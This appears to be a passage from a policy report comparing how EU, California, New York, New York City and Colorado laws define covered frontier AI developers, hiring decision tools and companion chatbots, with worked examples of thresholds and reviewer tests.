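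A narrower exemption would fix this with little added burden. Open-source providers could remain exempt from the duty to inform firms that build on their models, since those firms can read the published material. But providers of models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP would have to send the AI Office their compute figures and test results and name a contact in the EU. Most volunteer projects train far smaller models, so the change wouldn't affect them.

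## Who counts as a frontier developer in California and New York

In the EU, the duties for the most powerful models depend on the model, while in California and New York they also depend on the developer's revenue. Both states define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators in the two states had earlier tried thresholds based on compute alone, the cost of a training run, total spending on training and a lower revenue figure.

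### SB 1047: compute and cost

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, contained much heavier duties than either state has now. Developers would have had to be able to shut down their models, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version covered two kinds of model:

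1. a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million
2. a model that someone made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

The developer would have estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. If a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million, so it would have been exempt. At that price, the bill would have covered only runs above about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and if the price halved, only runs above 3.6 × 10^26. From 2027 a new state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

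The open-source objections centred on the fine-tuning rule. A copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer had to take reasonable safeguards against critical harm from derivatives too. Simon Lermen's team used less than a seventy-thousandth of that amount to remove the safeguards from Llama 2-Chat. A company that published the weights of a covered model would therefore have been responsible for copies that strangers had altered with little computation and that it could not recall. The committee addressed a separate worry, that the bill required a built-in kill switch, by pointing out that developers only had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

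Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He then appointed the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

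### SB 53: three definitions in two months

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and did not set how safe a model must be. The version of 8 July 2025 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's sponsors considered this narrow enough because companies training at that scale were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

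On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to protect smaller start-ups. The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had published nine days earlier. It justified the change by citing the working group's doubts about compute as a measure. But the working group had also advised against ordinary company-level thresholds, because small firms such as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models.

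In September Wiener raised the figure to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Others removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited a large developer's duties to models above the compute threshold of 10^26. The July text had required the developer's safety protocol to cover all its foundation models, or explain why some were safe enough to leave out.

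The new revenue threshold reduced duties for some laboratories and added them for others. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July amendment but has a basic set under the final law. A laboratory with $300 million gained most, since it would have had the full duties in July and now has only the basic ones. The final law also counts affiliates' revenue, which the July amendment did not.

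The committee does not say who asked for the $500 million revenue threshold. Among the main opponents on record, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and complained in September that the new figure left out small developers of dangerous models. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. The record therefore supports the view that opposition narrowed the bill, but not that these groups chose the revenue test.

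LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states. His objection to regulating only the largest models applies to this law too. Covered companies now mainly had to publish and follow their own plans, so a badly drawn definition would do them less harm, but this change does not give the public any more protection from the companies the definition leaves out.

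### Who may update the definition

The July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year. The committee supported this because training was becoming more efficient, so a model able to cause a catastrophe might soon need less compute. The Attorney General could have covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and would have had to ask the Legislature for a new law if smaller developers became dangerous.

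The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that the Legislature, not an official without technical expertise, should decide who is subject to a law. It also pointed out that the power was one-sided because it excluded small developers that new evidence might show to be a risk. In September Wiener removed the power.

The California Department of Technology must now review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the department must consider international and federal standards and the views of interested parties. Like the Attorney General under the July version, the department can consider tests of capability as well as compute and revenue. However, it can only recommend changes to the law.

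The National Law Review expects the review to change the law's scope over time, but that depends on whether legislators act on it. A new threshold now needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature, whereas the Attorney General could have set one by regulation after a public consultation. Companies that would lose from a change therefore have more chances to stop it. But the Attorney General could also have raised the threshold, so the old arrangement did not guarantee wider coverage.

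### New York's spending tests

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, had no revenue test when it passed the legislature in June 2025. It defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, or one distilled from such a model with more than $5 million of compute. Its duties applied to a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

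The last condition greatly narrowed the clause on distilled models, which seems aimed at laboratories that copy a strong model cheaply. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have had a frontier model but would not have been a large developer. The clause would mostly have applied to companies that had already trained their own model above the $100 million threshold and then made a smaller version of it.

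Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The criticism fit some duties, such as the one to implement "appropriate safeguards", but it fit the scope definition less well because every part of that definition depended on a number. Caitlin Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules.

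The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the spending tests and the distillation clause with California's definitions, almost word for word. It also dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes some remaining differences between the two states. New York developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and from 2028 it will recommend changes to the Act every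 year.

| Text | Compute (operations) | Money test | Modified and distilled models | Who can update the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training run costs over $100 million | Covers a fine-tune of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | A state agency, for the compute figures only |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Over 10^26 | None | No separate rule | Attorney General |
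| SB 53, 16 July 2025 | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue over $100 million | The developer's later training counts towards 10^26 | Attorney General |
| SB 53 as enacted | Over 10^26 | Revenue with affiliates over $500 million, for the heavier duties | The developer's later training counts towards 10^26 | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Over 10^26 | Run costs over $100 million, and total spending over $100 million | Covers a distilled model costing over $5 million | Legislature |
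| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue with affiliates over $500 million, for the heavier duties | The developer's later training counts towards 10^26 | Legislature, advised by the new office |

Neither state kept SB 1047's rule for people who modify someone else's model. Suppose a firm takes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further with 4 × 10^25 of its own. SB 1047 would have made the firm responsible for the result. The firm has no duties under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. The original developer's duties probably don't extend to the new version either, because the statute refers to modifications that "the developer applies". The trade groups had asked for an explicit statement of this but did not get one.

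### Three companies under the definition

Consider three invented companies, at the same price of $2 per chip-hour.

The first is a laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but earned only $20 million last year. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $111 million. The second is a retailer with revenue of $40 billion. It trains one general model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $67 million, and only the retailer's staff use the model. The third is a start-up that trains a strong small model on the output of a frontier model, using 10^25 operations at a cost of about $5.6 million.

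| Duty in California | Laboratory | Retailer | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about each model on release | Yes | Only if it releases the model | No |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments on release | No | Only if it releases the model | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | No |
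| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes | No |
| Risk a civil penalty from the state | No | Yes | No |

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, and New York's penalties also apply only to them. The laboratory must report an incident in which people die because it lost control of its model, but neither state's law sets a fine if it fails to report. In California, its safety staff could still sue over retaliation.

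The spending tests would have had almost the opposite result. The laboratory spent more than $100 million on its run, so both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered it in full. The retailer's run cost too little for either, and no version would have covered the start-up. If the owner of the frontier model had distilled it instead, the original RAISE Act would have covered the small version too. Under the current laws, that owner remains a large frontier developer, but its published risk plan doesn't have to mention the small model.

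The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if the laboratory's revenue jumps to $3 billion this year, it stays in the lighter tier until next year, when it becomes a large frontier developer. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory. A technology company could therefore pay for most of the laboratory's computing and still leave it below the $500 million revenue threshold.

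### Is revenue a good test?

Revenue is easy to check, but a developer has to estimate the market cost of a training run, and an outsider would need the developer's chip records to dispute that estimate. A revenue test also puts the heavier duties on companies that can pay for the lawyers and safety staff they require. According to SB 53's findings, the aim is to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier".

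The compute threshold already excludes most small companies. At $2 per chip-hour, no company can cross 10^26 operations for much less than $56 million, so a typical start-up never comes near it. Today the revenue threshold mainly spares companies that have spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on one model and have not yet sold much. These firms aren't small in the usual sense, and they may be at the frontier. If computing gets cheaper and more small firms pass 10^26 operations, the revenue threshold will spare more of them, which is the best reason to have one.

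The trade groups object that risk depends on the model rather than its developer's revenue. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has no customers. A young laboratory may even be riskier, because it has fewer safety staff and more need to release something quickly. The groups have an interest in this argument, since their largest members would have the full duties while smaller rivals would not, but that doesn't make it wrong. The working group also worried that company-level tests might cover giants in other industries that are only trying out AI. California and New York have largely avoided this by applying the revenue test only to developers that already meet the compute test. A large retailer, for example, would be covered only if it had trained a very large model.

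Capability tests would fit the risk better, but developers can run them only after training. It would be more practical to apply the heavier duties to any frontier developer with either $500 million in revenue or $100 million in total spending on training compute. The spending threshold, which comes from the original RAISE Act, would cover the first laboratory without burdening cheap projects, though legislators would have to adjust it as prices fall. They could also make the existing basic duties enforceable against every frontier developer at no cost to honest companies.

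### What the laboratories said

Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory among SB 53's registered supporters in September 2025, and none registered as an opponent under its own name. In its letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies, which it called "less likely to develop powerful models". But the revenue line applies only to companies that have already trained a model the law treats as powerful, so this is a weak defence of it. Anthropic also wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading laboratories already followed, and stop competitors from cutting back on them. A company that already bears the costs of such practices gains when its rivals must bear them too. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

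OpenAI also preferred federal rules, which was its main reason for opposing SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California and New York adopted a much narrower version of this idea. Each state can designate a federal incident reporting standard, and a company that follows it satisfies only the state's incident reporting duty.

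### Development and use in federal proposals

Congress could displace both laws. A 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Unlike the December 2025 executive order, which gave instructions to federal agencies, a statute could override state law directly. The definition of "development" would then determine which state laws are barred, because states could keep rules on how people use AI but not on how companies build it.

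The two frontier laws regulate both the development and the release of models. A company that wanted to avoid them could argue that they target development because they apply only to those who have trained a frontier model. The states could reply that many of the duties concern release. A developer has to publish facts about a model when it makes the model available to others, not when it trains it, and has to report harm whenever it happens. The whistleblower protections are closer to employment law. The rules on securing unreleased weights are the hardest for the states to defend, since they apply before anyone outside the company can use the model.

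A state could make its law safer by placing the duties on any company that offers a frontier model to its residents, whether or not that company trained it. This would also solve the problem of firms that modify someone else's model. But it would leave out models that a laboratory uses only internally, which currently fall under large frontier developers' risk plans and the summaries they send to the state. A laboratory may use its most capable model internally for months before release, and during that time those summaries are the state's only regular source of information about the model's risks.

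## When software counts as part of a decision in New York City and Colorado

Whether a frontier law applies depends on facts about a model and its developer, but laws on software that helps choose employees, tenants or borrowers depend more on how the customer uses it. One employer may reject everyone whom a CV-ranking tool scores below 60, while another glances at the same scores after reading every CV. Legislators must therefore decide how much a tool has to influence a human decision before the law applies. The EU mostly avoids this question for hiring because it treats tools that score applicants as high-risk however recruiters use them. New York City, Colorado and California all use some form of influence test, and the wording has become narrower in each place.

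### New York City's hiring law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies in the city from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law defines such a tool as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

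In ordinary English, a recruiter who reads a score beside each CV and gives it real weight is getting substantial assistance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, chose a narrower meaning in its rules of April 2023. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, a copy of the rules in a database of AI laws, limits the phrase to three situations:

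1. The employer relies solely on the tool's output and considers no other factors.
2. The output is one of several criteria and carries more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

According to the National Law Review, the rules probably cover a tool only if its output is the only factor in a decision or the most important one. Whether a factor is the most important depends on its rank rather than its size, which produces odd results. A score that counts for 12% is covered if eight other criteria count for 11% each, but a score that counts for 49% is not covered if an interview counts for 51%.

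New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published its first draft in September 2022 and revised it that December after a public hearing, according to CIO Dive. The December text, the department's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022), already contained the narrow reading, so that reading did not come from the second round of comments. That round brought 175 pages of written comments, according to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules*, and the department kept the narrow reading anyway.

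New York City's final rules widened the definition of machine learning and statistical modelling. The draft had counted a technique only if developers refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data, according to the law firm Proskauer. The final rules dropped that condition, which brought in simpler models. A simple model still falls outside the rules if the employer gives its score less weight than another factor.

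### What employers and inspectors did

Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one racial or gender group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that a low ratio has no consequences under the law. Employers decide whether the law covers them, and only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months.

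In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The study can't show whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used a scoring tool, others may have used one but given it less weight than an interview, and the rest may have ignored the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because no audit is posted in any of them, which the study calls "null compliance". The study also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, and a ratio below that is the usual rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that its tool was outside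 the law and published nothing.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The department relied on complaints and had received two in the law's first two years. It also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

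So the narrow definition explains only part of the silence. A department that found one problem where auditors found 17 would also have struggled to enforce a wider definition. But the narrow definition and the weak enforcement reinforce each other. An applicant who gets no notice doesn't know that a tool scored her, so she has no reason to complain, and without complaints the department had little reason to ask employers how they weighted their scores.

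The audits may also miss some of the harm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave open whether an auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If a fair tool ranked applicants and managers then ignored the women near the top, an audit of the tool alone would find nothing wrong. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe further problems with how reliable the audit data is and which groups the tests include. They sell software for these audits, so they know the practice well but stand to gain from stricter requirements.

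### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's first law, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, covered far more than hiring. It applied to a "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. A factor counted as substantial if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, even if its role was not large.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026. It replaces the state's earlier AI law from 1 January 2027 and covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software that processes personal data and computes scores, rankings or other output for decisions about people. Its duties apply to "covered ADMT", which companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Output materially influences a decision if it is "a non-de minimis factor",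 meaning more than a negligible one, and actually affects the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | "High-risk artificial intelligence system" | "Covered ADMT" |
| Influence needed | "Substantial factor": assists in the decision and could alter the outcome | "Materially influence": more than negligible and affects the outcome |
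| Main duties of companies that use it | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, a risk-management programme, impact assessments | Notice before use, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction of wrong data |
| Human review of an adverse outcome | On appeal, if technically feasible | "Meaningful human review", if commercially reasonable |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |

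In a dispute, the change from "could alter" to "affects" means the state needs evidence about a particular decision, whereas under the 2024 wording it could have pointed to what the software was able to do. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews, though a company might argue that truly independent review takes its tool out of scope.

The largest loss was the duty of care, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by their systems. They would also have had to look for discrimination through impact assessments. The 2026 act mainly requires them to tell people what happened. It also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to its software supplier or customer. A rejected applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, but the 2026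 act gives applicants no such right, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible.

Human review is stronger on paper than before. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". A person who has lost a job or a flat because of a score can ask for this review afterwards, but the company does not have to provide it before deciding.

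Colorado's rewrite also widened parts of the law. By dropping the term AI, the legislature brought in any computed score about a person, including the simple formulas whose status is still disputed in the EU. The 2024 act had treated banks as compliant if federal regulators already imposed equivalent rules on their AI. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* reports that the legislature dropped such conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, so the law now covers more of them. In return, a lender can use the notice it already sends under federal credit law, if that notice also includes what Colorado requires. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also lists new accommodations for health care, insurance, credit, education and medical devices. For example, most health-care organisations now have the full duties only for decisions about their own staff.

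### Who pressed Colorado to change its law

Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. Technology companies and business groups opposed it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, and the legislature adopted several of its recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*. The group's proposal used the phrase "materially influence", which Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes as a higher bar than "substantial factor".

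In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the theory that the ban might force models to produce false results.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's Attorney General in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* counts six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the act severely burdened AI development and would make developers promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice. The Justice Department then moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, where a neutral-looking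 system disadvantages a group, but exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, a briefing by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, connects the department's motion to the executive order.

Legislators replaced the act five weeks after xAI sued. The lawsuit probably strengthened the case for a rewrite, but it explains some of the changes better than others. Both xAI and the Justice Department attacked the discrimination duty, which the legislature removed. Neither complaint was mainly about how much a tool must influence a decision, and the new wording on that came from the working group. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites wider worries about overregulation and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in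 Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the act, as already sceptical of it.

In October 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 act was continuing and that the state had suspended enforcement. The suspension matters because the 2024 act formally remains law until the 2026 act replaces it on 1 January 2027. A federal proposal in July 2026 still mentioned the 2024 act's discrimination ban, as *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out.

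### The Attorney General's two tests

The legislature left the meaning of "non-de minimis" largely to the Attorney General, who can adopt "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". His department, the Colorado Department of Law, offered two versions in its August 2026 *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor isn't de minimis just because other factors are more important. The department would look at whether the decision-maker saw the output first, saw the primary evidence, and judged independently.

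Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor". A factor may meet this test when independent information played a significantly larger role. The department would look at whether the decision-maker analysed that information, understood the subject and had authority to decide.

Under both versions, the department would presume material influence if the output concerned the person, was consistent with the outcome, and was either reviewed by the decision-maker or used by the tool to screen what the decision-maker saw. The company could rebut this presumption under Standard 1 by showing, for example, that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it would show that a qualified person independently analysed substantial other information that supported the same outcome.

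According to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026), companies would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy. Industry groups in effect agreed. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked for Standard 2 to be strengthened and for software that screens people out before human review not to count. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's.

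The interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, approved of that choice but opposed the presumption. The Chamber argued that a trained reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for her own reasons, so agreement proves correlation rather than influence. At the hearing on 26 October, counsel for the privacy group EPIC made the opposite complaint, that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility.

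The Chamber is right that one agreement proves little. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the company has the reviewer, her notes and the software logs. The department has none of these until it investigates.

A stronger objection to Standard 2 is that "de minimis" normally means too small to matter, and a factor can matter without being substantial. If the final rules keep Standard 2, the department will have narrowed the act by regulation, much as New York City did with its law. Defenders of the standard can reply that the act already excludes trivial uses in a separate sentence, so "de minimis" must exclude something more. The Attorney General has to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups wanted more time. The act's duties begin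 on that date whether or not the rules are ready.

### California's narrower phrase

California's privacy agency narrowed its rules in a similar way. Its November 2024 proposal covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, for example by supplying a score that a manager used as a key factor. Business groups objected, and Governor Newsom urged the agency to limit the rules. The final version, adopted in 2025, covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

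Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that a tool substantially replaces people when a business uses its output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If the person meets all three conditions, the rules don't apply to the tool.

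California's rules leave out small companies that handle little personal data, while Colorado's act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. California is stricter in one respect, because from 1 January 2027 a business covered by its rules must either let people opt out of the technology or let them appeal to a human. Hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job are exempt from this requirement if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

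### One CV-ranking tool under four wordings

Suppose a company with offices in New York City, Denver and San Francisco buys a machine learning tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. Its recruiters could use it in four ways:

| Use of the score | New York City's rules | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act with Standard 2 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects everyone below 60 and nobody reads those CVs | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
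| A recruiter approves the top 20 without opening a CV | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The score counts for 25%, the interview for 40% and experience for 35% | Probably outside | Covered | Depends on the applicant | Outside |
| A recruiter reads each CV and records a verdict, then sees the score and may reconsider | Covered only if the score overrules the verdict | Covered | Probably covered only if the score changes the verdict | Outside |

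Suppose a company combines three scores, with the tool's counting for 25% of the total. Ana gets 70 for her interview, 70 for experience and 40 from the tool, while Ben gets 65, 65 and 80. Ben is hired, with a total of 68.75 to Ana's 62.5. Without the tool, Ana would have won by 70 to 65. The tool's score changed who was hired, yet the tool falls outside New York City's rules because the other two criteria each weighed more. The rules also cover using a score to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, but that probably doesn't help Ana either, since the company added up all three numbers without first reaching a conclusion from the other two.

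Standard 2 would probably protect Ana. Her low score was consistent with her rejection, so the presumption applies. The company can show that a qualified person analysed her interview and experience, but that information favoured hiring her. Carl got 30 on all three measures. His interview and experience fully explain his rejection, so the company could rebut the presumption. The same tool would therefore be covered for Ana but not for Carl in the same hiring round. Colorado requires notice before the tool is used, when nobody knows the scores, so a careful employer would have to notify every candidate.

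Under Standard 1, the company would have a much harder time arguing that its software wasn't part of the decision about Carl. A 25% weight isn't trivial, and it counts even if other factors weigh more. This makes Standard 1 both broader and easier to apply in advance.

### The nominal reviewer

A company can try to get around any of these tests by hiring someone to click "approve". Reading 1,000 CVs for five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or $3,300 at $40 an hour. Approving the tool's recommendations at ten seconds each takes under three hours and costs about $110. If those quick approvals keep the company outside the law, an influence test gives it a financial reason to pretend that a person is deciding.

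None of the current wordings lets an employer avoid coverage through a token human review. In New York City, an employer still relies solely on the score if the reviewer considers nothing else. In California, a reviewer isn't "involved" unless she analyses the output and other relevant information. In Colorado, she can't rebut the presumption without independent analysis. But a ten-second review and a five-minute one may leave the same record. Colorado's best safeguard, the ban on defaulting to the system's output, doesn't help here because it applies to reviews that people request after an adverse outcome, not to whether the law covers the original decision.

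Records of many decisions can show the difference between the two reviewers. Suppose the company's recruiters first judge a sample of CVs without seeing the scores, and they agree with the tool 80% of the time. A recruiter who judges each CV separately would then have about a 1% chance of agreeing with it 20 times in a row (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012), and about a two in ten billion chance of agreeing 100 times in a row. This test also addresses the Chamber's complaint, since an honest reviewer will usually agree with a good tool but sometimes differ. The Attorney General could make override rates one of his "objective indicators" and require companies to log the score, the decision and the time spent. The act already requires companies to keep the records needed to show compliance for three years, but it doesn't say that these must include such a log.

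A conscientious reviewer is a harder case. In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. People given no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't spending an employer's money, so real recruiters may do better. Still, the result suggests a person can read the whole file and follow the software anyway. Under California's test, such a person would count as involved if she met its three conditions, and the tool would fall outside the rules.

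The timing of the reviewer's judgement matters more than her qualifications. If she writes it down before she sees the score, the company has evidence that the tool didn't shape it. Standard 1 listed this as a way to rebut the presumption. Standard 2 relied on independent analysis, expertise and authority, which a company can document even if the reviewer saw the score first. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft accepts "other contemporaneous evidence", so a judgement recorded before seeing the score could still help a company, but Standard 2 doesn't require it.

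Lawmakers could also drop the influence test and regulate every tool that scores people for a consequential decision. Companies could then no longer avoid the rules by adding a nominal reviewer. But the rules would also burden companies whose staff really do decide for themselves, and those companies would have less reason to pay staff to read applications carefully, which most applicants would want. That burden seems modest when the duties are as light as Colorado's. It would have been much heavier under the 2024 act, which required impact assessments for each covered system.

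Colorado would still have a gap where the software produces no score. The act excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, so a vendor could replace its score with a written summary of each CV. The draft rules limit this by treating any opinion or characterisation as an inference, so a summary that describes an applicant as a weak communicator would go beyond summarising. But a summary that leaves out the applicant's most relevant job contains no opinion. A recruiter who reads only that summary would reject the applicant on the recruiter's own judgement, and no log of scores and overrides would show the software's role in the rejection.

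## What counts as a companion chatbot in US state law

Companion chatbots are software that people talk to as friends, partners or confidants. Laws on them apply based on the software's relationship with the user rather than, as with hiring software, on how much a tool influences the person making a decision. Since 2025 state legislators have required companies that run companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, remind people that they are talking to a machine and keep sexual material from minors. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven states with chatbot laws in June 2026. Legislators were responding partly to lawsuits, most of them filed by parents whose children had harmed or killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

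Many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. If a law covers only "companions", a role-play app has to refer a suicidal teenager to a crisis line, but the assistant he normally uses for homework may not have to.

### Capability, behaviour and intent

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) identifies three main ways to define a companion chatbot: by what the system can do, how it behaves, or what its maker designed it for.

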